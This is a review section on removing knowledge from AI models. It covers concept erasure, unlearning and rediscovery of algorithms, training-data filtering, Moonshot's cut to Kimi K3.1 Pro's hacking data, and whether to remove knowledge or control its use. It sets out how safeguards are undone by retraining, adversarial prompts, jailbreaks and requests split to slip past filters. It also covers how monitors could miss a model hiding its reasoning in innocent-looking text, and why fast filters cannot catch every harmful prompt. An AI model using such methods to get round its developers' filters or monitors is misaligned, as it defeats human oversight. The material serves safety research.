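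Light retraining can also bring erased concepts back. *Erased or Dormant?* (2025) tested two widely used erasure methods and found that erased objects returned in convincing detail after a little fine-tuning. In *Memory Self-Regeneration* (2025), Polowczyk, Polowczyk and colleagues started with a few images of the erased concept, generated more by blending them, and trained a small add-on to the model. For nudity, they counted the test prompts that produced it, as a percentage of the original model's count. The last column of the table gives FID, which measures how far a model's ordinary pictures are from real photographs. Lower is better, and the original model scores 17.

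| Erasure method | Nudity before retraining (%) | Nudity after retraining (%) | FID before retraining |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPM | 54.9 | 81.0 | 17 |
| ESD | 20.4 | 68.3 | 18 |
| MACE | 9.2 | 24.7 | 18 |
| EraseDiff | 0.0 | 7.0 | 233 |

EraseDiff resisted retraining best of these four, but it had ruined the model's pictures in general. With MACE, adversarial prompts produced nudity 69% of the time even before retraining, although it otherwise looks like a good compromise.

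As with language models, retraining an image model on the erased material also teaches it that material again, but Polowczyk and colleagues have evidence that doesn't involve retraining. They took a picture of the erased concept, used the unlearned model to turn it step by step into noise, and then had the model rebuild it. A model erased with ESD could still reproduce the picture, while the reconstruction from one erased with MACE drifted away from it. ESD therefore seems to have suppressed the concept, and MACE seems to have changed more of what the model had learned. Such checks are uncommon. *Erased but Recoverable* (2026) notes that most work on erasure pays little attention to whether it lasts through later fine-tuning.

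### Deleting a result and asking for it again

Pictures of a blue triangle don't take much inventing. Yang proposed a test for results that do. The purpose was to find out whether AI can discover things or only recombine what it has memorized, but the same test would show whether a removed concept stays gone:

1. Choose a theorem or algorithm and unlearn its whole forget-closure.
2. Check the removal with reworded and multi-step questions, a search for traces in the model's activations, and a brief retraining.
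3. Give the model only permitted basic facts and tools, and ask it to find the result.
4. Check the answer automatically, using a proof checker for a theorem or hidden tests for an algorithm.

A model that had lost the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm and the ideas leading up to it would have to find its own efficient method for string search. The tests would have to measure running time as well as correct matches, or a slow method would pass.

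Yang ran no experiments, and the proposal leaves open the hard choice of which facts the model may start from. The forget-closure includes even elementary facts about strings, so someone has to exempt some of them, and that choice largely determines how difficult the test is. Yang suggests that the model might reason about "prefix functions", but programmers use that name for the table at the centre of the algorithm, so a prompt that mentioned it would give away the main idea.

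### Twenty algorithms, unlearned and requested again

Zhao, Luo and colleagues (2026) turned the proposal into an experiment in *Can Large Language Models Reinvent Foundational Algorithms?*. They used unlearning to target 20 classic algorithms, including Knuth-Morris-Pratt, one at a time in three open models with 4 to 12 billion weights.

The researchers first taught the model to decline questions about the algorithm. Then they had it write many answers to such questions and rewarded those that were readable and revealed nothing about the algorithm. Another language model judged the answers. The researchers left programming problems out of this training so that the model would not learn to refuse them. Afterwards, between 90% and 96% of test answers, depending on the model, revealed nothing about it.

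Zhao and colleagues then gave the model a programming problem with a time limit that only a method about as fast as the missing algorithm could meet. The model could run Python code and submit a solution. If the solution failed, a copy of the same model wrote comments on what had gone wrong, and the model tried again. The researchers ran 128 trials for each algorithm and level of help. The table shows the percentage of trials in which the models succeeded with Knuth-Morris-Pratt.

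| Model | No hint | General hint | Step-by-step explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 0.0 | 15.6 | 56.2 |
| Qwen3-4B-Instruct | 0.0 | 0.0 | 31.2 |
| Gemma-4-12B | 0.0 | 3.1 | 85.9 |

Even the prompt without a hint described the problem and said how efficient the method had to be, which implied that a fast solution existed. These models still could not find the algorithm. A general hint about the approach helped a little. When the hint spelled out the steps in ordinary language, the largest model usually wrote a working program. This fits the evidence that a model can use a short, precise description of something it has lost.

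Knuth-Morris-Pratt was one of nine algorithms that no model recovered without hints. The other eleven were each recovered at least once. The easiest was Kadane's algorithm, which finds the run of consecutive numbers with the largest sum. It needs only one short idea, and the models recovered it in 83% to 98% of trials. They recovered Dijkstra's algorithm for shortest paths in 9% to 88% of trials, depending on the model, but it was also among the least thoroughly removed. Between 18% and 28% of the models' test answers still revealed something about it, so some of those successes may have been recall.

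Zhao and colleagues treat the recovery rates as an approximate upper limit on what the models could invent, since any leftover memory would help. But recovery rates of zero are weaker evidence of inability than they look. Unlearning may also have made the models worse at reasoning. Gemma's score on a mathematics competition fell from 82% to 67% after it unlearned Knuth-Morris-Pratt. Training that rewards a model for not revealing an algorithm might also steer it away from ideas that lead there. The models could still usually write the program when given step-by-step explanations, but following an idea in the prompt is easier than coming up with it.

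In another experiment, Zhao and colleagues blocked four models, including two with 27 and 31 billion weights, from writing words associated with the algorithm's name. They did no unlearning, so the weights were unchanged, and the models could still write the method itself. Even so, the average recovery rate fell by 23 percentage points. The names don't explain how the algorithms work, but the models apparently used them to recall the rest of what they knew, so losing a name can leave a model unable to use much of the knowledge it still has.

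*AInstein*, by Mishra, Sahu and colleagues, similarly rewrites known discoveries as puzzles without their usual terms. A correct answer cannot establish that a model worked out the solution, because the model may have recognized the puzzle despite the new wording.

The models in the main experiment also gave up early. Without comments on their failed attempts, their answers grew shorter from round to round, and some blamed the testing software. For Qwen3-4B-Thinking, comments from a copy of itself raised the average recovery rate across all 20 algorithms from 20.5% to 30.1%, and comments from a stronger model raised it to 36.6%. It recovered the same number of algorithms in all three cases, so more persistence helped it find algorithms it could already recover more often but didn't help it find others.

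These models are small, and much stronger ones now exist. Nobody has run the full test on the strongest models, whose makers do not release the weights. If recovering a concept takes several insights and the chances of reaching each one multiply, moderate improvements in each could raise the recovery rate from zero to a substantial level.

### Models trained only on old text

A cleaner way to keep a discovery out of a model's training data is to use only text from before it. *Wieszcz-XIX* (2026) introduces models trained on Polish text from before 1918 and lists similar ones. These include Ranke-4B, with cutoff dates from 1913 to 1946, and TypewriterLM, which has 7.24 billion weights and was trained on English text from before 1913. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a larger model, with 13 billion weights, trained on 260 billion tokens of English text from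 before 1931.

In February 2026, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind suggested training a model on data only up to 1911 to see whether it could find general relativity, which Einstein published in 1915. Michael Hla, an independent researcher, has come closest to trying this. 张 describes how Hla trained a model called Machina Mirabilis on text from before 1900 and gave it observations that had led physicists to quantum mechanics and relativity, including the photoelectric effect, in which light knocks electrons out of metal. The model once suggested that light breaks up into many separate pulses, which is close to Einstein's idea of light quanta.

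The model did not develop the idea, and most of its answers were failures that imitated the language of old physics books. Hla had even given it an important part of the answer, Einstein's 1907 thought experiment about a person in a lift who cannot tell gravity from acceleration.

Choosing a cutoff date is not enough to keep later knowledge out. Libraries record some dates wrongly, and old books come with modern introductions and footnotes. Levine and colleagues also found that modern software for turning scanned pages into text sometimes inserts modern facts. They filtered their documents with a classifier that looks for telltale phrases. Facts about Franklin Roosevelt's presidency and the New Deal still got into an earlier version of the model, and some details of the Second World War and the United Nations got into the larger one. The researchers also used current language models to train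 the model in conversation, which they acknowledge shapes its behaviour in anachronistic ways.

*A Language Model from 1913* (2026) measures leakage with questions about 2,344 historical events. A correct answer about an event after the cutoff suggests a leak. Wrong answers about later events are evidence against a leak only if the model can answer questions about earlier ones, since a weak model might have learned a fact and still get the question wrong. Such a broad test could also miss a single footnote about relativity, which might be enough to spoil a trial of rediscovery.

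The 1930 model is a small but cleaner test of building something new from parts. Levine and colleagues showed it several programs in Python, a language that dates from 1991, and asked it to write others. They counted a problem as solved if at least one of 100 attempts worked. The model solved far fewer problems than an otherwise identical model trained on web text, and every success was either a one-line program or a small change to an example. Its best success came after it was shown a program that encodes a message by moving each letter five places along the alphabet. It wrote the decoder by changing a plus sign to a minus, and seems to have combined the example with the idea of reversing an operation. Performance improved slowly with model size across the series.

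Zahavy (2026), in *LLMs can't jump*, argues that language models cannot make some discoveries, even in principle. On this view, Einstein could not have generalized from data, because there was hardly any, or deduced his axioms, because deduction starts from axioms. He had to guess a new explanation. Zahavy thinks that language models have no mechanism for this, although they could plausibly derive the consequences once someone supplied the axioms. 张 reports a related result from Sendhil Mullainathan and colleagues, who trained a model on the orbits of simulated planets. The model learned a different wrong law for each planetary system instead of Newton's law of gravity.

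Even if this is right about relativity, it gives little reason to expect that an algorithm can be removed. Mullainathan thinks the AI that disproved Erdős's conjecture made a real conceptual advance, even though it combined ideas already in the mathematical literature. Rediscovering a removed result requires only this kind of recombination when the result is recent and the ideas behind it are widespread. Knuth-Morris-Pratt needs no new axioms, and a computer can check any proposed method in seconds.

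Historical models can't settle the matter yet because they are too weak. Levine and colleagues estimated in April 2026 that they could collect over a trillion tokens of old text, enough for a model about as capable as the original ChatGPT of 2022. If such a model failed to find general relativity, we would learn little about current systems.

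## Leaving the material out of training

Models trained on old books lack information about later discoveries. A developer can create a similar gap for a single subject by leaving chosen material out of the training data (data filtering). The developer has to choose the subject before training starts, and changing it later can mean training a new model.

Of the practical methods, filtering has the strongest claim to remove a concept. Unlearning methods try to imitate a model that was never trained on certain texts, and a filtered model is such a model for every text the filter caught. It has no suppressed copy of those texts that a reworded question or a little retraining could bring back. But it can still learn the missing material from texts the filter missed, infer it from scattered hints, or build it from familiar parts.

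### A keyword list, then a classifier

In *Deep Ignorance*, Kyle O'Brien, Stephen Casper and colleagues tried to keep models ignorant of biology that could help someone make a weapon. They tested the models on the biology questions from WMDP, which cover related but harmless knowledge.

They began with 15,231 research papers that experts had chosen as relevant. A language model extracted technical terms from these papers, and the team kept 6,178 that were specific enough to the subject. Their filter has two stages:

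1. Keyword list: a document stays in the training data if it contains fewer than two of the terms. About 92% of documents pass at this point, and checking them takes little computing power.
2. Classifier: a small language model, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, reads the rest and drops those that score above a threshold.

The team's stronger filter drops every document that contains two or more of the terms, without using the classifier. It dropped 8.42% of documents from the main phase of training and 9.36% from a shorter final phase with more scientific text. The weaker filter filters the main phase the same way but uses the classifier in the final phase, where it dropped 4.96%.

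Both filters were designed to remove more than necessary. On a test collection, the keyword list caught 98% of the relevant documents, but only 44% of the documents it flagged were relevant. The team also trained a model on data filtered by a much more lenient classifier, which removed only 0.94% of documents from the main phase. So most of what the stronger filter removed was probably harmless. Building and running even the most compute-intensive version of the filter took less than 1% of the computation used for training.

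### What the filtered models knew

The team trained each 6.9-billion-weight model from scratch on 550 billion tokens of text. For the filtered models, it repeated some documents to make up for the ones it had removed.

A model can do well on WMDP's biology questions without knowing any biology, since always choosing the longest answer scores 46%, compared with 25% for random guessing. The team therefore removed 405 questions that three other models had answered correctly from the options alone. They also used a second format, in which the model rates each possible answer separately, so it cannot compare them. The table gives the models' scores on these tests and on MMLU, in per cent.

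| Training data | Multiple choice | Answers rated separately | MMLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | 43.0 | 36.3 | 44.9 |
| Stronger filter | 35.4 | 24.4 | 43.2 |
| Weaker filter | 34.0 | 26.8 | 44.8 |

When the models rated each answer separately, filtering lowered their scores to about the level of guessing. On multiple choice, the filtered models kept between 50% and 58% of the unfiltered model's advantage over guessing. The team suspects that much of this remaining advantage is test-taking skill. When the team optimized changes to the filtered models' activations to produce correct answers, multiple-choice scores rose but scores for separately rated answers did not. The team also added false versions of the research papers to the final phase of training. This often raised the filtered models' scores, perhaps because even false biology helped them guess.

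The low scores don't seem to come from unfamiliarity with multiple-choice questions. Extra training on about 99,000 documents of such questions raised both the unfiltered model's score and the weaker-filter model's score by about two points, so the gap between them stayed the same.

The test may still overstate how well the filter works. The filter's keywords came from papers in the same collection that WMDP's writers used for their questions, so the filter fitted the test unusually well. A developer worried about a real danger would also need to filter out relevant material that no benchmark covers.

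### Retraining for 10,000 steps

The team then tried to teach the models the missing subject by retraining them on 24,453 relevant papers. They went through the collection twice, for 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens in total. For comparison, they also retrained unfiltered models protected by circuit breaking, an unlearning method similar to RMU. Circuit breaking trains small add-on matrices to push a model's activations on forbidden texts away from their original direction.

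Earlier safeguards usually failed within a few hundred steps. The filtered models resisted for up to 10,000 steps, more than ten times as long as the safeguards added after training.

Retraining on Wikipedia articles about other subjects quickly undid circuit breaking but left the filtered models' scores unchanged. The models could hardly have learned the missing biology from those articles, so the ones with circuit breaking must still have had it in their weights, while the filtered models had little or nothing to recover.

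But 10,000 steps is little protection against a determined person. The whole attack took about 17 hours on two graphics processors, and anyone able to run 100 steps could probably run thousands more. The team expects the main obstacle to be getting good training material, since creating WMDP's datasets and questions cost more than $200,000. They do not know how much effort collecting truly dangerous texts would take, or how well retraining on them would work.

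### The open-book test

Someone who has the right text may not need to retrain the model. The team wrote 1,000 multiple-choice questions from the abstracts of biology papers. They designed the questions to be hard for a non-expert who had not read the abstract and trivial for one who had. The filtered models did well when the abstract was in the prompt.

This supports Shumailov and colleagues' argument that a user can supply what a developer has removed. But finding an answer in an abstract is much easier than using unfamiliar knowledge to plan something, so the test doesn't show how much the filtered models could have done with the material. The team also points out that a person who can search for a dangerous document could read it without the model's help.

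Adding circuit breaking to a filtered model stopped it from answering correctly even when the prompt included an abstract containing the answer. However, none of the models withstood retraining combined with an abstract in the prompt.

### Precise facts and general tendencies

Filtering has been less successful at preventing bad behaviour. Two other teams removed toxic or otherwise harmful text from training data and then trained the models to behave safely. The filtered models were sometimes easier to manipulate than unfiltered ones. *Deep Ignorance* reports further tests on two models from one of these studies, each with 1.7 billion weights. The filtered model resisted retraining only slightly better than the unfiltered one, and it was much more likely to comply with harmful requests when the prompt contained examples of compliance.

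The team hypothesizes that filtering works for precise knowledge that comes from a small share of documents, such as scientific facts. They expect it to fail for general tendencies, such as being rude or complying with harmful requests, because these need no precise knowledge. A model can learn to be rude from ordinary words and to comply from ordinary instructions, and no filter can remove all of those.

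The evidence fits this hypothesis but doesn't test it directly, because the two sets of experiments differed in model size, training data and attacks as well as in the kind of material removed.

The hypothesis also does not account for whether a model could work out the missing knowledge from what it still has. The Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm is as precise as Oakmoor's birthday and also appears in only a small share of documents, but a capable model might still construct it after those documents are filtered out.

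### Filtering single tokens

Filtering out whole documents often means either losing useful material or keeping some of what the filter was meant to remove. If an article about growing vegetables contains one sentence about food poisoning, a filter for medical content must either drop the gardening advice too or leave that sentence in. Models can learn from such fragments. OpenAI's GPT-2 trained on English documents but picked up some basic French from phrases quoted in them.

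In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) tried filtering individual tokens instead. They aimed to remove medical knowledge, a harmless stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving related subjects such as biology.

To label tokens, the researchers used a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a model's activations down into features that people can often interpret. They counted a token as medical if it strongly activated at least two of the 600 features they had found related to medicine. They then extended the label to neighbouring tokens that activated at least one, in order to catch whole phrases such as "insert the catheter". Running the autoencoder on all the training data would have taken too much computation, so they used its labels to train a small classifier. The classifier uses the text on both sides of a token, since "virus" may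 be a term from medicine or from computer security.

They then tried two ways of filtering. With loss masking, the model still reads medical tokens but does not learn to predict them. Removal also replaces each medical token with a placeholder, so the model never reads the original.

Both ways of filtering tokens worked better than dropping whole documents. In models with 521 million weights, filtering tokens reduced medical knowledge as much as filtering documents did, but reduced knowledge of biology less. This advantage grew with model size, up to the largest models tested, at 1.8 billion weights. After token removal, the largest model predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with 1/7,000 of the computation, compared with about 1/30 after document filtering.

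Rathi and Radford gave larger models proportionally more text, so computation grew roughly with the square of the number of weights, and these fractions can be converted to model sizes. On medical text, the 1.8-billion-weight model trained with token removal was about as good as an unfiltered model with 1.8 billion/√7,000 ≈ 22 million weights, and the one trained on filtered documents was about as good as an unfiltered model with 330 million. The smallest model they trained had 61 million weights, so the figure of 7,000 is extrapolated from the trend in larger models.

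The filtered models also scored near chance on two medical exams. When asked everyday health questions, those trained with token filtering often wrote nonsense, such as "Bone cysts are a type of bacteria".

A model that lacks knowledge of a subject can still be trained to refuse questions about it. Rathi and Radford trained their models to refuse health questions while still answering others. The model trained with token removal refused about twice as many new health questions as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the others. A model may only need to recognize that a question contains unfamiliar words, which would explain why this training works for medicine but not for toxic language, where the words are familiar. The document-filtered model learned the distinction badly and refused many ordinary questions too.

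Filtering depends on good labels. When Rathi and Radford flipped some of them, even a small increase in errors made filtering much less effective. A stricter threshold can make up for a poor classifier, but it also removes more useful text. Rathi and Radford warn that filtering could start to work less well as models get much larger, because those models might learn a subject from the few examples the filter misses. Their classifier looks for text about medicine, so it may miss text that improves a model's medical ability without mentioning medicine.

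### Keeping the knowledge in removable weights

Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Data Filtering*, let the model read the unwanted subject but tried to keep it from spreading over many weights, by reserving a small part of every layer for it. In their largest model, the reserved part included 64 of the 4,096 hidden units in each layer. They trained the model on three kinds of text:

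- Text labelled as the unwanted subject changes only the reserved weights.
- For a sample of text labelled as harmless, the reserved weights are off, so the model learns to do without them.
- All other text trains the whole model in the usual way.

After training, they set the reserved weights to zero. If θ*r* stands for the reserved weights and θ*o* for the others, this changes the model from (θ*r*, θ*o*) to (0, θ*o*).

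This method tolerates missing labels better than filtering does. Shilov and colleagues trained a model with 64 million weights on children's stories in English and Spanish, with Spanish as the unwanted subject. In one run, they left 20% of the Spanish text unlabelled, so the model trained on 144 million Spanish tokens in the usual way. After they deleted the reserved weights, the model was only as good at Spanish as an ordinary model trained on 965,000 Spanish tokens, or 0.7% of that amount. If a filter had missed the same text, the model would have learned from all of it.

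The reason seems to be that the reserved weights had already become good at processing Spanish. The model used those weights to process unlabelled Spanish text, so training on that text mostly changed them rather than the other weights. Among models with 8 to 64 million weights, the larger ones learned less Spanish in their other weights.

In a more realistic test, they trained a model with 254 million weights on English Wikipedia and tried to remove biology. They compared their method with a filter that dropped biology articles and a stricter one that also dropped medicine, chemistry and environmental science. At any level of general performance, their method left the model worse at predicting biology text than either filter did. Their method also slowed training on other subjects by about 5% to 6%.

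Both teams compared their methods with RMU by retraining each model on the missing subject until it predicted text on that subject as well as an unfiltered model did. The table shows how much text this took, with the amount for RMU set at 1.

| Method | Medicine, 1.8 billion weights | Biology, 254 million weights |
|---|---|---|
| RMU | 1 | 1 |
| Filtering documents | 1.5 | 6.5 to 7 |
| Filtering tokens, loss masking | 3 | not tested |
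| Filtering tokens, removal | 13 | not tested |
| Deleting reserved weights | not tested | 7 |

In the biology experiment, the RMU model resisted relearning for 50 steps, or 13 million tokens of biology. The model with deleted weights and the model from the stricter filter each resisted for 350 steps, or 92 million tokens, and the model from the weaker filter for 325 steps. Part of the deleted-weights model's resistance may come from general weakness, since the deletion also made it slightly worse at other subjects. Shilov and colleagues compared it with a weaker-filter model that had been trained less and was equally good at other subjects. In the later stages, the two learned biology at about the same rate.

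Compared with RMU, document filtering did far better in the biology experiment than in the medical one. One possible reason is that a Wikipedia article usually keeps to one subject, whereas medical remarks appear on all kinds of web pages. The models also differed in size, and each team trained its own version of RMU. So filtering is not always "ten times more resistant than unlearning".

### Kimi K3.1 Pro

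All these models were small, and the tests mostly measured factual knowledge. In October 2026 the Chinese company Moonshot AI reported a much larger case in its *Kimi K3.1 Pro Tech Blog*, which introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro as the company's most capable open-we. model. Anyone can download and modify an open-weight model, and the company cannot recall it after release, so Moonshot tried to limit the model's hacking ability beforehand.

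Maier explains in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (2026) that Moonshot had noticed its model getting steadily better at finding and exploiting software flaws as training went on. The company traced the improvement to security material in the general data for mid-training, which follows the main pretraining, and to security tasks in the reinforcement learning that came next, in which a model is rewarded for succeeding at practice tasks. Moonshot removed the security data from both stages. It kept the general coding data, as Baptista reports in *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model* (2026).

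The company then compared the released model with a version trained without these cuts. In its internal test, a model has to write working attacks on recently disclosed flaws in real software. The version without the cuts solved 90.5% of the tasks, and the released model solved 81.0%. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the previous model, Kimi K3, solved 33.3%. Removing the data therefore prevented only about a sixth of the improvement, since the score rose by 47.7 points instead of 57.2.

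The drop may be somewhat larger than the scores suggest, because a model passes a task if any of three attempts succeeds. If all tasks were equally hard and the attempts independent, a score of 90.5% would mean a success rate of about 54% per attempt, and 81.0% would mean about 43%. These figures are rough because real tasks vary in difficulty. But a person attacking real software can also try more than once, so the score over several attempts is probably more relevant.

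Moonshot also had a more modest goal than removal, which was to avoid releasing open weights that were better at hacking than what was already available. Maier notes that the company ranked the model below closed models that had been public for at least three months. On the same test, a rival open model from DeepSeek scored 85.7%.

### Why filtering worked in one case and hardly in the other

The two cases differ in almost every respect that might matter.

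| | *Deep Ignorance* | Kimi K3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Specialist facts | Skill at exploiting software flaws |
| Size of the model | 6.9 billion weights | Nearly 3 trillion weights |
| Related data kept | General biology | General coding |
| Stages filtered | All of training | Mid-training and reinforcement learning |
| Information in the test | A question, with or without options | The program, its source code and a hint |
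| Score before and after (%) | 36.3 to 24.4, where guessing gives 25 | 90.5 to 81.0 |

One plausible explanation is that the material was cut only after pretraining. Moonshot built K3.1 Pro on K3, so the model had probably already been trained on a great deal of text about security. Later training could have taught it to use that knowledge better without adding to it. In that case, the experiment provides little evidence about a model that was never trained on the material.

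Overlap between the removed material and the remaining data could also explain the result. A security flaw is a kind of programming error, so a model that learns to read large programs, find mistakes and test its own code also learns most of the skills an attacker uses. Biology also has some overlap, but general knowledge of cells does not imply the result of a particular experiment.

Earlier knowledge can't be the whole explanation, because K3 had the same pretraining and solved only a third of the tasks. Either the further training on general data added most of the skill, or the cuts missed a lot of security material. Moonshot has not published how much it removed. If general training did add the skill, it may have built on security knowledge from pretraining or made the model good enough at programming to find attacks itself, and the scores fit both explanations.

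A strong model may also be able to fill gaps that would stop a weak one. K3.1 Pro has about 400 times as many weights as the models in *Deep Ignorance*, and far more training on long tasks. Rathi and Radford found instead that filtering was more effective in larger models, but they measured how well models predicted medical text. Their models were probably too small to work out much medicine for themselves.

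The tests also measured different things. Moonshot's test gave the model the source code and a hint about the flaw, so it was more like the open-book test than the closed-book one. Filtered models, too, did well on the open-book test. K3.1 Pro might do worse if it had to recall security facts with nothing to read, but the exploit scores don't measure that.

One of these explanations could be tested with fairly little compute. All the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance* were trained on filtered data in both the main and final phases, but the team also released an unfiltered model from the end of the main phase. Someone could train that model through the final phase on filtered data, which would take 50 billion tokens instead of the 550 billion for both phases. If it still scored well on biology, late removal would be a likely reason for Moonshot's small effect. If it scored about as low as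 the fully filtered models, the stage of removal would matter less, at least for facts. The same test for hacking would take much more compute, because someone would have to train a strong coding model from scratch without any security material.

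## Removing knowledge or controlling its use

Moonshot had to limit Kimi K3.1 Pro's hacking ability before releasing the weights, because afterwards it could no longer supervise how anyone used the model. A company that keeps its weights on its own servers can instead leave the knowledge in the model and limit who may use it, and for what (use control). Researchers disagree about how far to rely on each approach, partly because they have different models and different dangers in mind.

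### Three positions

The case for removal is clearest for models whose weights are released. O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered their training data because anyone who downloads a model can retrain it to undo its safeguards. Lee and colleagues' distillation experiments support this, since one of their models behaved almost as if it had never learned Korean but relearned it quickly. Deeb and Roger's argument also applies to models that stay on a company's servers. A successful jailbreak (a prompt that gets around a model's safeguards) can bring out dangerous facts that a model merely withholds, but no prompt can make a model recall facts that its weights no longer hold.

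Bogen, Cooper and colleagues (2024) make the fullest case against relying on removal in *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think*. They argue that removing data from a model doesn't guarantee that the model can't produce the same information. A model that never saw a certain phone number can still write it, because it has learned what phone numbers look like. Even after a company removes all of a person's records, a model that has learned from similar people might infer that person's state of health from a few public details that a user types in. School chemistry is enough to derive the formulas of some toxic molecules, and removing all of it would be far too broad.

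Shumailov and colleagues had reached a similar conclusion because users can supply a missing concept themselves. Bogen and colleagues add that the harm depends on what people do with an answer. Someone who already has dangerous instructions might ask a model only to explain the parts they don't understand, and each explanation could be harmless on its own. They compare the hope for a model that can do everything except one bad thing to the computer scientist Ed Felten's "Fallacy of the Almost-General-Purpose Computer". Nobody knows how to build a PC that is as useful as an ordinary one but can't be used to infringe copyright.

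Their advice is closer to controlling use, though they have reservations about that too. They suspect that people who ask for unlearning often care mainly about a model's outputs, and they suggest that researchers who want to influence policy focus on outputs. They expect filters to fail sometimes, and think courts and regulators should ask whether a company made a reasonable effort.

Other researchers want to remove knowledge and also control its use. In *Deep Ignorance*, filtering the training data and circuit breaking each made up for some of the other's weaknesses. On this view, removal can be temporary as long as it makes recovery slow or difficult enough for other safeguards to catch it.

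### What a delay is worth

Lee and colleagues defended this view in an online discussion of their distillation work. They accepted that a very capable model might work out again what it had lost. But they thought this would probably take longer and more explicit reasoning, giving a developer who monitors that reasoning a chance to intervene.

One reader objected that if the developer stops every attempt the monitor detects, an attempt will eventually escape detection, either by luck or because the model has hidden its reasoning in innocent-looking text. The reply was that stopping attempts doesn't push the model to hide anything unless the developer also uses the monitor's verdicts in training. That seems right about the model, but a person who can try many times may still succeed by luck, even if the model never learns to hide its reasoning.

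A small calculation shows what removal could add. Let *q* be the chance that one attempt recovers the knowledge, and *m* the chance that the monitor catches an attempt that does. Then

chance of an unnoticed recovery per attempt = *q* × (1 − *m*).

Suppose that a model still holds the knowledge, so *q* is 1, and that the monitor catches 90% of the answers that reveal it. One attempt in 10 gets through. If removal cuts *q* to 0.05 and the longer reasoning helps the monitor catch 98%, only one attempt in 1,000 gets through. If nobody is monitoring, *m* is zero, and one attempt in 20 succeeds after the same removal. These figures are invented, but they show why the argument that removal makes knowledge harder to recover is much stronger for a monitored model than for released weights.

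The argument also assumes that the model has to write down its reasoning. Greenblatt found that Gemini 3 Pro could often combine two or three facts without writing out any reasoning, so a monitor might have only the answer to check. An algorithm that takes many steps to work out would be harder to recover this way than a family relationship that follows from two facts.

One person's work can be enough to recover removed knowledge for many others. Someone who recovers an algorithm can write it down, and someone who retrains a released model can post the new weights. For a released model, the time the first capable person needs therefore matters much more than the difficulty for an average user.

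A delay is most useful when someone can act during it. Anthropic makes this argument for the filters on its Claude models. When it launched Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it conceded that preventing every broadly effective jailbreak was probably impossible. It aimed to make the remaining ones slow and costly enough that it could detect them before anyone used them on a large scale.

Delay also matters when knowledge loses its value over time. In a draft scale for rating jailbreaks, Anthropic imagines a user tricking a model into finding Log4Shell, a serious software flaw that became public in December 2021. Just before then, the discovery would have helped an attacker a great deal. Today it would score zero, because the flaw is well known and every security scanner detects it. If removing knowledge from the model had delayed the discovery by a month in 2021, defenders could have used that month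 to find and repair the flaw.

For knowledge that is already public, removal may buy no time at all, because people will take the cheapest route available:

cost of recovery = the smallest of (working it out again, finding a text and pasting it in, retraining the model, asking another model).

Removing a concept from one model makes the concept harder to work out with that model, and perhaps harder to train back in. It doesn't make the concept harder to look up elsewhere. A programmer whose model has lost the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm can find it in a textbook in a minute.

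### Measuring the delay

Relearning tests already measure how much retraining a model needs to recover removed knowledge, in steps or in words of text. Tests of rederivation could count attempts. If each independent attempt succeeds with probability *p*, a success takes 1/*p* attempts on average. By this measure, the reasoning version of Qwen in Zhao and colleagues' experiment needed about six attempts to recover the Knuth-Morris-Pratt algorithm with a general hint, and about two with a step-by-step explanation.

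Without a hint, the model failed in all 128 trials. But a model with a true success rate of 2.3% would fail 128 times in a row about 5% of the time, so the experiment shows only that a success probably takes more than about 43 attempts on average. That many attempts may be an obstacle for a user whom a company is watching, but someone who has downloaded the weights could have a computer make them unattended.

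When people do part of the work, their time is a better unit of measurement. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes the safety documentation for Claude Mythos 5.2 on an exercise that could serve as a template. Teams used the model on difficult scientific tasks, and graders estimated that reproducing their reports without it would have taken 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for work done with an earlier model, Claude Opus 5.5. Of the 32 participants in two scenarios, 27 said they could not have finished within 16 hours without the model.

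These are estimates of what a whole model adds, and nobody timed teams using a model with the knowledge removed. An evaluator could measure the effect of a removal by giving some teams the full model and others a version without the knowledge, with filters switched off for both, and comparing how long they took. Developers would have to repeat the test with each new model, because one that reasons better would recover the missing knowledge faster.

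### Filters and the paraphrase closure

A filter checks a user's prompt, the model's answer or both, and blocks what its developer has forbidden. This avoids the problem of finding knowledge in the weights, but the filter still has to recognize the forbidden meaning in every form in the paraphrase closure. A filter that looks for "9 March 1961" will miss Ruth Oakmoor's birthday in Hindi, in a line of code, or in an answer that says she was born exactly forty years before the bridge opened.

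The rest of the forget-closure is also hard to protect. A user can ask for Oakmoor's age on the day the bridge opened, and later ask when the bridge opened. Neither answer alone gives her birthday, so a filter that judges each exchange separately has nothing to block. Anthropic responded to this kind of problem by keeping all traffic on its most capable models for 30 days, partly to find attacks spread over many requests. The company promised not to train on the data, but watching for combinations still reduces users' privacy somewhat.

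A filter must also contain some form of what it blocks. Bogen and colleagues point out that a company can delete every picture of Spiderman from an image generator's training data, but a filter that blocks pictures of him still needs information about what he looks like. In Oakmoor's case, the company would have to store the date she asked it to erase. Storing a scrambled version would not help much, because anyone with access to the filter could test all 67,200 possible dates.

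Filters have advantages over unlearning. A filter can check each question and answer directly, while an unlearning method has to generalize from the examples in its forget set. Developers can also correct a filter without changing the model. If the filter blocks too much, they can loosen it later because the model's abilities are still intact.

### A theorem about weak filters

Ball, Gluch and colleagues (2025) prove in *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* that, for some models, no fast filter can recognize harmful requests in every form.

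Let *G* be a source of harmless prompts, varied enough that a filter can't simply keep a list of them. They prove that there is a model *M* and another source of prompts, *G*′, which can make *M* produce harmful answers, such that every filter *F* that runs much faster than *M* satisfies

Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*′] ≈ Pr[*F* accepts a prompt from *G*].

A filter that lets through 99% of the harmless prompts therefore lets through about 99% of the harmful ones, and one that blocks most of the harmful prompts also blocks most of the harmless ones.

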